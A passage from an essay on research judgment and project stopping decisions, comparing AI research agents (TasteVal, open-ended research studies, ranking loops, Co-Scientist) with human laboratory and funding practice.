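Because the Coder stays the same, TasteVal can also measure the effect of better decisions alone. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58x at low reasoning effort and 1.29x at the maximum. It had no more access to the code at the higher setting, so the improvement seems to come from thinking longer about which experiments to run and what the results meant. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current run had finished. It searched the literature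 more widely and often wrote down the numbers it expected. The extra work made it a further 1.38 times as efficient, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement.

### The same model with and without a Coder

Jaffe and Sherburn worried that a Researcher might choose better if it could see the code, so they had Opus 4.8 attempt each of the eight tasks six times, writing and running everything itself. They compared these attempts with those in which it had directed the Coder, another copy of the same model.

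| | Researcher directs a Coder | One agent does both |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier (95% interval) | 0.84x (0.45–1.78) | 0.80x (0.38–1.80) |
| Average fees for using the models, per attempt | $190 | $101 |
| Training runs | Fewer | About three times as many |
| How often it scored its work | More often | About half as often |

The ratio of the two multipliers is 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.67. If the divided pair reaches some score in 40 hours, the single agent would need about 28 hours to match it at one end of the interval and about 67 at the other. This is strong evidence that dividing the work doesn't double the computing a project needs, but it doesn't rule out that a single agent would save up to 12 hours in every 40. A laboratory would notice a loss of that size, though at the recent rate of progress, newer models would make it up in under two months.

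The interval is also for an average over eight tasks with one model. Dividing the work could hurt performance on one kind of task and improve it on another without changing the average much.

The two arrangements reached similar scores, but the agent that ran its own code ran many more trials, perhaps because it could start a quick one without writing a full description for someone else. It was also slightly more likely to chase random fluctuations in the validation score. The divided pair may have been less prone to this because the one deciding had to request each experiment and wait for a report, though nobody tested that explanation.

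The comparison is not perfectly even. The single agent used maximum reasoning effort throughout, while the Coder worked at a lower setting, and it could read the scoring program, which the Researcher never saw. The single agent also matched the divided pair for about half the fees. If it had spent the other $89 on more reasoning, as Opus 5.0 did with some success, it might have done better than the pair.

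Some judgment also stayed with the Coder. If a run did not follow the description faithfully, the Coder had to notice, rerun it and mention the problem in its report. In the arithmetic example, the engineer who distrusts the training curve would be the Coder, and she might find the faulty data loading before the surprising result reached the director. The project would still depend on her hands-on knowledge, but the director would not need it to choose the next experiment.

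This arrangement works only if the Coder programs well. Opus 4.8 is a strong programmer, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not repeat the comparison with a weaker one. The Researcher could have written the code equally well but wasn't allowed to. The result therefore counts against the strong version of the tacit claim, that the judge must have worked on the particular project, but leaves open the weaker version, that the judge needs experience of the field.

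No such comparison exists for people, because all 24 experts worked through the Coder. Researchers who normally write their own code may lose more from the division than a model does. If so, the 2.3x multiplier overstates Opus 5.5's advantage over experts working in their usual way.

### When the Researcher can't see the score

In the standard tasks, the Researcher gets a validation score that closely tracks the final one. Most research has no such score, so a team has to decide for itself what counts as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks by removing the validation data, the validation scores and the description of how scoring works. The Researcher was told only that its work would be scored on data it could not see.

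| Model | Score visible | Score withheld | Share of multiplier that remained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12x | 0.54x | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14x | 0.057x | 40% (13–110%) |

Both multipliers fell by half or more, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts did not attempt the harder versions, so the figures compare models working without a score to people who had one. The experts might have slowed down just as much without a score.

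Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data looked like. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a held-out part of its training data, and those scores often predicted its final score poorly. Choosing what to measure had thus become a research decision, and Opus 4.5, the weaker model, often made it badly.

Jaffe and Sherburn did not run the single agent on these versions, which would have been a harder test of dividing the work. An agent that handles the data directly might notice sooner that the test it built is misleading. When every report includes a reliable score, the Researcher has less need to look at anything else.

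### Predicting results from the record

If a Researcher can predict how an experiment will turn out, it can use the compute for one whose result is uncertain. To measure this ability, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four tasks. They gave a model the task, the description of one experiment, and the descriptions and scores of the earlier experiments in that attempt, then asked it to predict that experiment's validation score.

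Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. Suppose the score usually moves by 0.02 from one experiment to the next. A forecaster who repeated the last score would be off by about 0.012 on average. Even a perfect forecaster would be off by at least 0.004, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. They estimated this minimum by running 24 experiments nine times each. Models' average error is about halfway between the two figures, which would be about 0.008 in this example.

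A model that only reads the record can therefore predict a good part of what will happen next, much as the new copies in rTaste could from a plan. But Jaffe and Sherburn did not compare these forecasts with forecasts from the Researcher that had directed the attempt. They also supplied the earlier scores every time, so the experiment can't show how much the history helped.

The forecasts have improved steadily but slowly. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around 2030. The compute multiplier has grown much faster since December 2025, so more accurate score forecasts are probably not the main reason. A Researcher may not need exact forecasts to choose well, as long as it can tell which experiments are worth the hours they take.

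### What the Researcher still has

In TasteVal, the Researcher does not see the code, but it chooses every experiment, reads every report and keeps its own notes. The comparison therefore separates judgment from execution, but not from knowledge of the project's history. A panel that met once a month to score proposals would know much less about the project, as would a new director who took over after 20 hours.

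A condensed history may still be enough. Jaffe and Sherburn limited each model's working memory to 200,000 tokens, so the software compressed or dropped older material on long attempts. In preliminary tests, models that could hold far more text did no better without the limit. However, they could reread the old reports and their notes at any time. Nobody has yet given a half-finished attempt to a new Researcher with only those documents and compared the new Researcher with the one that started the work.

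The tasks are also easier to direct than most research. Jaffe and Sherburn supply the problem, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. Good solutions mostly combined known methods. When an AI model compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature, it found none with an entirely new component, and the human submissions had none either. TasteVal therefore can't show whether dividing the work makes a team more likely to miss an unexpected discovery.

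### Laboratory heads who have left the bench

Human laboratories have long separated deciding what to study from running the experiments. *Accounting for Impact?*, a study of biomedical research in the Netherlands, describes laboratory heads who work mainly in an office. They win grants, hire staff and look for promising topics, while junior colleagues and technicians run the experiments. Other heads still do experiments themselves, so researchers can compare the two groups.

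The most detailed comparison comes from Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2013), in *Adaptating Organization in Science*. They surveyed the heads of 396 biology laboratories at Japanese universities and analysed the 309 that had at least one junior researcher and one PhD student. Each head rated the role of people of each rank in six tasks, from choosing a subject to writing papers, as 0 (none), 1 (supporting) or 2 (leading). In about half of all the laboratories, the head had a leading role in doing experiments or analysing data.

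Each extra point on the score for the head's part in experiments and analysis was associated with about 59% more citations per researcher in laboratories whose heads described their goals as mostly basic research, and about 32% fewer in more applied laboratories. *Organizational design of University laboratories* (2015), the published version of the study, also found that overlapping roles were more productive in basic research, while strict separation was more productive in applied research.

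Shibayama and colleagues expected this pattern because plans in basic research change more often and depend more on noticing the unexpected. One interviewee said that heads who only manage often misread results and give foolish instructions, which their staff then follow. Whoever ran the experiment might easily tell true signs of a discovery from false ones when no one else could. As with Collins's laser builders, part of the knowledge seems to stay with the people who handle the equipment.

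The survey can't establish that working at the bench makes heads choose better. Shibayama and colleagues adjusted for the head's earlier citations, the university's rank, the budget and the hours the head spent on research, but they could not measure staff ability directly. A head with excellent staff might have more time for experiments and also get more citations. Even if bench work does help, this could be because a head in the room hears about problems within hours. In that case, a head who got prompt and complete reports might do as well without doing bench work.

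That would also explain why TasteVal found no measurable loss from dividing the work. Its Researcher worked on one project, could watch every run live and had a clear target. In those respects it was more like the head of an applied laboratory with unusually good reports than a busy professor directing exploratory work through students.

The survey also offers evidence for combining the two jobs by letting the people who run experiments help plan them. Each extra point for their involvement in planning was associated with about 52% more citations per researcher in basic laboratories and 43% more in applied ones, though the applied figure is less certain. The benefit seemed to come from involving junior staff with doctorates. In basic laboratories, giving PhD students a leading role as well did not help and may have done harm. Shibayama and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to motivation,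 since people work harder on experiments they helped choose, but an AI Coder may not need that motivation.

Other surveys also link separation with more predictable research. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) used 89,575 scientists' reports of what they had done for a paper to distinguish leaders, who direct and present the research, from supporters, who collect, analyse and discuss data. Teams with a smaller share of leaders produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers were cited more in the short term but had less influence in the long term. However, this may be because teams that set out to extend an existing idea need fewer leaders.

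Murayama, Nirei and Shimizu (2015), in *Management of science, serendipity, and research performance*, studied unexpected discoveries using survey responses from scientists in Japan and the United States about whether a paper had answered a question that was not part of the original project. Such findings were more common when the leading scientist also managed the project, although the advantage was smaller in larger projects. When different people filled the two roles, larger projects published more papers.

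This is a looser comparison than the one in the Japanese laboratories, because managing a project here means designing it, organising the team or raising the money. A leading scientist who leaves those jobs to someone else may still choose the experiments. Only about 6% of the roughly 4,400 scientists had no part in management, so there were few fully separated projects to study. The link with quality is also uncertain. In the working paper, Murayama and colleagues found no relationship between unexpected findings and citations in a simple analysis, and found one only after adjusting for the fact that scientists choose which surprises to pursue.

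They also thought that a separate manager who had enough of the scientists' specialist knowledge could still make good use of surprises. The survey did not measure how much the managers knew, so it can't distinguish the effect of managers no longer running experiments from the effect of appointing managers who never understood the work.

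## Deciding when to persist and when to abandon

A research director who no longer runs experiments must still decide when a project has failed often enough to drop it. By then the project always has a history, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting it.

### A worked stopping rule

Suppose success on an idea is worth 20 months of work. If the idea is live, each month of work succeeds with probability 0.2, and if it is dead, work on it never succeeds. The team initially thinks the idea is equally likely to be live or dead.

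Let *p* be the probability that the idea is live. Another month brings in 0.2 × 20 × *p* = 4*p* on average, so it is worth its cost as long as *p* is above 0.25. The team doesn't need to look further ahead, because each failure lowers *p*. If the next month isn't worth paying for, no later month will be either. After *n* failures,

*p* = 0.5 × 0.8^*n* / (0.5 × 0.8^*n* + 0.5).

| Failures that count | Probability that the idea is live | Expected gain from another month |
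|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.247 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 0.21 | −0.17 |

The team should therefore carry on after four failures and stop after five.

Suppose that bugs, since fixed, ruined two of the five months. Those two months would have failed whether the idea was live or dead, so they are not evidence either way. Only three failures count, so *p* is 0.34 and the project should continue.

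A very short record of the attempts, such as "five attempts, two ruined by bugs", is enough to decide whether to persist with a project or abandon it. The original proposal isn't enough, because it is the same document whichever choice is right. But someone has to know that bugs caused those two failures, usually the person who ran the experiments.

A team that stops after five failures, not realising that two were due to bugs, loses 0.51 on average. A team that wrongly blames bugs for two real failures works two months too long but loses only 0.17. So it makes sense to blame a bug for a doubtful failure once or twice. But a team that can always find a bug to blame will never stop, and it will lose 1 for every month it spends on a dead idea.

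The threshold also depends on what else the team could do. If its members could earn a net 0.5 a month on another project, the effective cost of a month on this one is 1.5. The threshold then rises to 0.375, and the team should stop after three failures. The Gittins index makes the same kind of comparison between a project and its alternatives.

### Why people hold on too long

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, started much of the research on it. He asked 240 business students to play an executive who allocates research and development money between two divisions of a company. Half of them chose which division would get the first $10 million, and the rest learned that someone else had chosen. Staw then told them how that division had performed and asked them to split another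 $20 million between the two.

Students who had made the first choice themselves and then learned that it had gone badly gave the division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave it between $8 million and $10 million. Better information doesn't explain the extra money, because students who had inherited the bad choice saw the same results. Liking the division they had picked doesn't explain it either, because students whose own choice had done well gave it much less.

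A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that people tend to commit more to a failing course of action when they were responsible for the first decision and when they have already spent money on it. Much of this evidence comes from people spending imaginary money. A 1997 study by Staw and two colleagues, which followed California banks for nine years, found a similar pattern in real decisions. Banks wrote off more bad loans after senior executives left, although financial trouble might have led banks both to replace executives and to write off loans.

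Escalation makes the stopping rule harder to apply. The researcher who knows which failures were caused by bugs is often the one who chose the idea, and so has the strongest motive to blame bugs. An outsider may be more willing to stop but may count all five failures, including any caused by bugs. Persistence alone doesn't prove bias, though, because a team in the example that continues after four real failures may look stubborn but is right to continue.

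### What it costs to move elsewhere

Researchers also have a legitimate reason to persist, because work in a new area tends to have less impact. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work across millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals a researcher cited in a new paper with those cited in the researcher's recent work. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work reached the most-cited 5% of their field and year, compared with only about 2% of those furthest away.

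Part of this gap could arise because people move when their work is already going badly, so Hill and colleagues also looked at moves prompted by outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic or the retraction of a paper that a researcher had built on. These moves carried a penalty too. The researchers may still have been right to move, since their old line of work might have done even worse.

A pivot penalty makes the alternatives to a project less attractive, which lowers the stopping rule's threshold for continuing and justifies more patience. But a team that drops one project usually starts another in the same field, which is a short move by Hill and colleagues' measure. The penalty is therefore a better reason to stay in a field than to stick with a particular project.

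### Managers who can end a project

Most public funders leave researchers alone after awarding a grant. ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology, is an exception. Its programme directors, who all have research doctorates and normally serve for three years, can change a project's budget, deadline and goals or recommend ending it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) uses Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney's analysis of the agency's internal records to describe how the directors use these powers.

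Every quarter, a programme director rates each project green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (missed a critical milestone and may not recover). The table gives the chance of each rating in the following quarter.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

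A red rating is a bad sign, but about a third of red projects had a better rating one quarter later. The agency has no fixed rule for ending projects, and some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row and ran to the end. A rule that ended every project after two red quarters would have stopped them. But the one-third figure probably overstates the chance of recovery, because a project gets another rating only if the agency lets it continue.

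Programme directors rarely ended projects early. The National Academies report that 25 of 440 completed projects, or 6%, ended early. Elsewhere they give the number completed by the end of 2015 as 234, which would make the share 11%. All but three of the projects that ended early had a red rating in their last quarter.

When a team misses a milestone, the programme director first tries to find out why and what the team learned. A miss does not automatically lead to a bad rating or a cut. If the target was too ambitious, the director and the team may agree to lower it, postpone it or drop it. If the team met its targets easily, the director may make the next ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed along the way. Finding out why a team missed a milestone is much the same task as separating failures caused by bugs from failures of the idea, except that the programme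 director questions the team instead of running the experiments.

In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that programme directors responded more to poor performance than to strong performance when they changed budgets and deadlines. Projects that they shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term results than uncut projects of about the same final size. Having less time or money therefore doesn't explain the difference on its own, which suggests that the directors mostly cut weak projects. But a cut can also disrupt good work, and nobody knows what these projects would have produced with full support.

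Being able to stop also changes which projects are worth starting. The idea in the worked example is worth 2.5 at the outset to a team that can stop after five failures. If the team had to continue for a year unless it succeeded, the idea would be worth 1.0. With a three-year commitment, it would be worth −10.5. A funder that can end projects can therefore justify backing riskier ones.

ARPA-E does seem to take more risk at the start. About half of its projects would not have been funded if the agency had chosen the proposals with the highest review scores. In a separate study, Goldstein and Kearney found that programme directors tended to choose proposals on which experts disagreed, with no significant loss in short-term performance. But because programme directors both select and manage projects, this result could be due to good selection, good management or both.

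### Funding people instead of projects

Another approach is to fund researchers for a long time and let them decide what to drop. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied life scientists funded this way by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). In the period they studied, HHMI funded scientists for five years at a time, was lenient at the first review, and let them change direction freely. NIH grants were usually shorter and tied to a particular project.

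The three economists compared 73 HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, and weighted the comparison group to have similar records before the HHMI appointments. They estimated that HHMI support led to 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work. One would expect increases in both very successful and unsuccessful papers if the scientists took more risks.

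HHMI chooses people it expects to do exceptional work, and matching on past records can't account for everything its selectors noticed. It also gives its investigators more money and prestige. The study can't separate the effects of selection, money and prestige from the effect of patience.

Even if HHMI's way of funding people caused the whole difference, that would not show that researchers should persist longer with each project, because long-term funding also lets them abandon projects quickly. An HHMI investigator can carry on through early failures, but can also drop a project in its second month without losing the grant. An NIH-funded researcher who has promised specific results may find both harder.

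### Outside review or continuous involvement

If commitment to earlier choices is the main problem, a newcomer should be better at stopping projects. ARPA-E provides a partial test, because 70% of its projects changed programme director at least once. After adjusting for organisation type, initial award and planned length, the National Academies found no significant relationship between changing director and whether a project ended early, or whether its final rating was green or red.

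This is weak evidence against escalation. With so few early endings, the analysis could easily have missed an effect. Projects that ended early also had less time to change director, which could have hidden a tendency for new directors to end projects more often.

The result is more useful as evidence about handovers. The analysis found no visible harm from a change of director, which suggests that someone can judge a project without having followed it from the start. But the new directors had much more than a proposal and a column of ratings. They could talk to the research team, and technical contractors who stayed with the programme smoothed the handover.

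The evidence as a whole favours leaving the decision to someone between an outside panel and the original team. A panel that sees only a list of failures will sometimes hold irrelevant ones against a project, while a researcher who answers to nobody will sometimes excuse failures that should count. ARPA-E's programme directors question the team at least once a quarter, understand the technical reasons for a failure, and control the money, but the idea isn't theirs. However, nobody has had an outside panel, a manager and the original team judge the same failing projects and then continued all of them to see who was right.

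### How AI agents judge their own progress

AI agents have trouble deciding when to abandon an idea. They can mistake noise for progress and persist with an idea that won't work, or give up on one that might still work because it failed a weak test.

The noise problem appears in TasteVal, where a Researcher directs experiments that a separate Coder runs. Jaffe and Sherburn read some of the transcripts and found that the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs. These experts later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, a leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

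Suppose scores from identical runs follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. A change that does nothing will appear to beat a single baseline run half the time. Ignoring gains smaller than *s* reduces this to 24%, and ignoring gains smaller than 2*s* reduces it to 8%. A Researcher that never measures *s* can't apply either rule, and may spend weeks building on changes that did nothing.

Fable 5.1 also rarely gave up on an idea while an experiment was running, and usually cancelled experiments only because of bugs. One reason is that it put several training runs into each experiment, whereas the human experts typically changed one thing at a time. The table covers experiments that passed the monitor's check, and the human figures come from the best attempt at each task.

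| Researcher | Experiments cancelled per attempt | Share of accepted experiments | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 5.4 | 12% | 1.00x |
| Opus 5.0, made to keep thinking | 3.4 | 16% | 2.11x |
| Opus 5.5 | 1.6 | 7% | 2.30x |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.3 | 6% | 1.29x |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.6 | 3% | 1.72x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.1 | 1% | 1.60x |

When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments, it often wrote down explicit criteria for stopping the experiment in progress. It also cancelled almost three times as many experiments as it otherwise did. This suggests that the model could already set stopping rules but usually didn't. However, it also had more time to watch each run, so the written criteria may not have caused the extra cancellations.

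Cancelling more experiments does not necessarily show better judgment. GPT-6 Astra hardly ever cancelled anything and still used its computing time more efficiently than the experts. With only 40 hours of computing time on a fixed problem, a Researcher can do well by choosing good experiments and letting them finish.

Older models were more likely to stick with their first idea. Once OpenAI's o1 had a working solution, it typically spent the rest of its budget adjusting that solution's settings. In the last ten hours of computing, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts still improved their result, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. But TasteVal can't test whether a model would abandon a whole project, because it requires every Researcher to use the entire budget.

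Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more opportunity to make mistakes. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed from the data a model was built for. They gave each question to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and separate funds for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

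The authors rejected both agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, then dropped them when the tests failed. The agents had tried their most ambitious ideas first, so they were left with the least interesting ones.

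When deciding whether to stop, the agents counted failures that were hardly evidence. Suppose a quick test on a small dataset would reveal a live idea only 5% of the time. A failed test would then lower the probability that the idea is live from 0.5 to just 0.49. The agent working on changed data rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

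The agent working on personas also made the opposite mistake. It had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours because an early test looked good. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but the agents could stop sooner if a second agent judged that they had done enough.

After these early choices, neither agent started over, although both had time and more than half of their model budget left. They reran experiments and added checks, but when AI reviewers criticised the basic design, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and the human authors later raised many of the same objections. Outside review identified real problems but changed little, because the agents were free to treat a fundamental objection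 like a minor one. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

When the personas agent received an extra 24 hours, it spent nine of them testing a new method, which failed. The researchers required a finished paper and did not let the agents conclude that they had nothing worth publishing. This may have pushed the other agent towards writing up its failures as a general result.

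A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in a different way. The agent spent most of its $3,000 trying different hypotheses, so it had little money left when it began a larger test of one, and it ran out with almost 100 hours left. It did find a dataset with real changes in it, whereas the earlier agent had mostly worked without one.

This evidence comes from only two research questions and five runs, including two pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The models tested are no longer the strongest. Opus 5.5 was almost three times as efficient as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, though that benchmark doesn't test the decision to start again.

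Other studies also suggest that agents do not always act on evidence they have noticed. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed or reversed the evidence behind the correct answers to questions about biological data. Claude agents noticed when evidence was missing but often kept the same answer, and still earned 77% of the credit. They may have been relying on biology they had learned in training. Doing so would be sensible if the data looked unreliable, but new research has no known answer to fall back on.

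Deciding when to stop searching for evidence raises a similar problem. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, cites work in which trained search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases. It also cites a finding that models may stop after a certain number of steps instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact. An agent with that habit would apply the stopping rule in the worked example by stopping after five failures, regardless of their cause.

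### Why good labels are scarce

Training or testing a judge of when to stop requires examples of good and bad decisions to abandon an idea. ResearchTrails, the dataset of decisions taken from the code histories of published papers, looks like a promising source. Gong, Gu and colleagues labelled 76.3% of its decisions as retained, 12.1% as superseded (replaced by a later decision), and 11.5%, or roughly 1,500, as abandoned (removed without a clear replacement).

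But these labels record what the researchers did, not whether they were right. A decision counts as retained if it was still in the code when the history ended, even if it contributed nothing, and an abandoned one might have worked with another week of effort. The dataset also misses ideas that researchers dropped before saving any code. Most importantly, every project in it became a conference paper, so it has no examples of researchers abandoning a whole project, and the 11.5% rate covers only parts dropped from successful projects.

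The histories may be more useful for learning how to investigate a failure. When Gong, Gu and colleagues had a model look for patterns across projects, several involved finding the cause of a problem before trying another method. One was to build a small, simple version of the problem to separate possible causes. Another was to measure the result differently, in case the measurement was at fault rather than the method. In two demonstrations, giving GPT-5.6 Sol such patterns changed its advice from trying a remedy to finding out which component needed repair. A director needs this information to decide which failures count.

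Abandoned projects are hard to label because no one finds out what would have happened if the team had continued. Records show the months wasted on a bad idea, but a good idea dropped too soon looks the same in them as a bad one. A judge trained on such records would therefore get many examples of persisting too long and almost none of stopping too soon, and could learn to recommend stopping too early.

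In the worked example, 500 of 1,000 ideas are live, and 336 of those succeed within five months. The team abandons the other 664 ideas, of which 164 are live. Almost a quarter of the abandoned ideas would eventually have worked, even though the team followed the best possible rule. So if a rival later succeeds with one of them, that doesn't show that abandoning it was a mistake.

A laboratory could learn more by continuing a random sample of abandoned projects. When a project is close to the threshold, one extra month costs 1 and brings in 0.99 on average. But only about one project in 20 would succeed in that month, and another failure would not show that an idea could not work. Ten extra months would reveal 89% of the workable ideas, at a net loss of about 4.2 per continued project.

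AI agents could make this cheaper. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of one TasteVal attempt at $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert. A laboratory could have agents continue a random sample of the projects its researchers had dropped. A success would show that the dropped idea had been viable, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the agent might have stopped too soon or tested the idea badly, as the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did.

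## Building a research system around ranking steps

A judge that is right only two times in three could still speed up a project that consults it hundreds of times. To find out whether it does, someone has to put the judge inside a working research system and measure what the whole system achieves, because tests of single decisions can't show this.

### A ranker inside a search loop

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, did this at Meta with AIRA-dojo, an agent that tackles machine-learning tasks by writing and running programs. The agent keeps its programs in a tree, in which each branch leads from a program to a modified version of it. One cycle has four steps:

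1. The agent picks the program with the best validation score so far as the parent.
2. A language model writes 15 modified versions of the parent, without running any of them.
3. The ranker compares the versions two at a time in a knockout. For each pair, it reads both plans and both programs, along with earlier programs from the tree and their scores.
4. The agent runs only the winner and adds it to the tree with its score.

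When time runs out, the agent submits the program with the best validation score. A knockout among 15 versions takes 14 comparisons instead of the 105 needed to compare every pair, but it finds only a winner, not a full ranking.

Foster and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks involving text and tables. The agent attempted each task ten times and had 24 hours on one data-centre chip for each attempt. On their scale, 0 is the worst result any agent had achieved and 1 is the best published result. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the programs and ranked them, so a stronger ranking model can't explain the gains.

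| How the agent chose among the 15 versions | Average score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| The ranker read them | 0.711 | 42% |
| The ranker could also run short pilot experiments | 0.729 | 70% |
| The agent ran all 15 and kept the one with the best validation score | 0.748 | 100% |

The last row is an upper bound rather than a practical method, because Foster and colleagues counted only the running time of the winning version. Choosing a version at random is equivalent, on average, to writing just one.

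With either ranker, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score it reached in 24 hours with random choice. These figures exclude the ranker's reading time of about 40 minutes per attempt. Including it lowers the 0.711 figure to 0.708.

The statistical evidence is modest. On a randomly chosen task, an attempt with a ranker had about a 59% chance of beating an attempt without one, and the confidence interval starts just above 50%. The chance was the same with and without pilots, so the evidence that pilots improved the final result is weaker than the averages suggest.

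### How much history helps

To study the ranker with fewer resources, Foster and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of program versions from earlier attempts at 40 other tasks involving images, video and sound. The ranker had to predict which version led to the better program, counting all the later programs built on it. This label measures the value of a line of work instead of a single experiment. It is biased toward versions that scored well early, because the agent kept building on them, which gave them more chances to lead to a better program.

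The ranker chose more accurately when it was given more of the earlier programs and their scores. This is the most direct evidence so far that a judge needs a project's history. None of the studies of decision forks, including Taste-Bench, varied the length of the record in this way. In ResearchTrails, where the histories listed decisions without results, predictions stopped improving after about five decisions.

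When the models cited earlier results from the history in their written reasoning, their choices were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.4% when they didn't. When they cited at least five different scores, their choices were right 81.2% of the time. Some of this difference may arise because pairs with many close precedents are easier to judge. The history was also unusually tidy, since every entry was a program with a score. The failed runs, doubts and half-finished ideas in a laboratory notebook are harder to use.

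### What short pilots add to judging on paper

GPT-5 picked the better version in 64.7% of pairs by reading alone. When it could first run experiments for five minutes, it picked correctly in 78.5%. Thirty minutes raised this to 82.8%, and four hours to 84.0%. More thinking helped much less. Claude Opus 4.8 reached about 69% when it weighed the written arguments of three leading models, including its own.

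The ranker read the complete code, so vague proposals can't explain the errors it made before anything was run. The code determines the result, apart from random variation, but a reader can't work out in advance what a long training run will do. A five-minute trial therefore helped, while a more detailed proposal would not have helped much.

The choice still did not require hands-on experience. One agent ran the pilots and summarized what it found, then a separate call to the model made the choice from that summary. A short summary could evidently convey what the pilots revealed, at least on tasks with a numerical outcome.

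Designing the pilots also took judgment. To save time, the agents trained on less data, checked results on a single data split, or trained for fewer rounds. Their choices were more accurate when they kept the full data. The choices were much less accurate when the agents left out the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation, because the candidates often depended on those details. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied made a similar mistake when they dropped ideas after weak tests.

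The agents also tended to stop too soon, so Foster and colleagues told them they had 45 minutes when they really had five. After each pilot, another call to the model either proposed the most informative next experiment or ended the testing. Both changes made the choices more accurate.

### How many candidates to rank

In the offline tests, the ranker beat a random pick by more when it had more candidates. A rough calculation shows why, assuming that the candidates' values follow a bell curve and a judge picks the one it scores highest. The table shows how far above average the chosen candidate would be, in standard deviations. The calculation converts GPT-5's accuracy on pairs into a correlation of about 0.44 for reading alone and 0.78 after five-minute pilots.

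| Candidates | Reading only | After five-minute pilots | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| 15 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 1.74 |

Real gains would be smaller, because Foster and colleagues removed pairs with nearly equal results. But even a mediocre judge is useful when candidates are easy to write and take a lot of resources to run. By this estimate, better judgment can also help more than extra candidates, since five candidates with pilots give a better result than 15 without.

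The ranker didn't help once the programs had run. Foster and colleagues used it to pick the final submission from the two to ten programs with the best validation scores. Its picks did worse than the program with the highest score, and the gap widened as it chose from more programs.

The loop works partly because people had already supplied the task, the data, the measure of success and the deadline. The agent can't conclude that the measure is misleading or that another task would be more useful. It also runs one winner at a time without calculating what the result would reveal about the other candidates, so it doesn't address the difficulty with linked projects.

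### Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses

In biology, a pilot experiment can take weeks, so a system may have to rank many ideas before anyone tests one. Google's Co-Scientist ranks ideas in a tournament. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe how a scientist writes a research goal and several agents, all built on Google's Gemini models, divide up the work.

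One agent proposes hypotheses and another reviews them using a literature search. A ranking agent then compares them in pairs. Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200 on the Elo scale used in chess, and its rating rises or falls as it wins or loses. The ranking agent compares the leading hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns and gives weaker ones a single quick comparison.

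The results shape the next round. One agent combines or simplifies the leading hypotheses to make new ones, which compete like any others. Another summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to every agent's instructions. Co-Scientist therefore has a history too, but one of arguments between models instead of experimental results.

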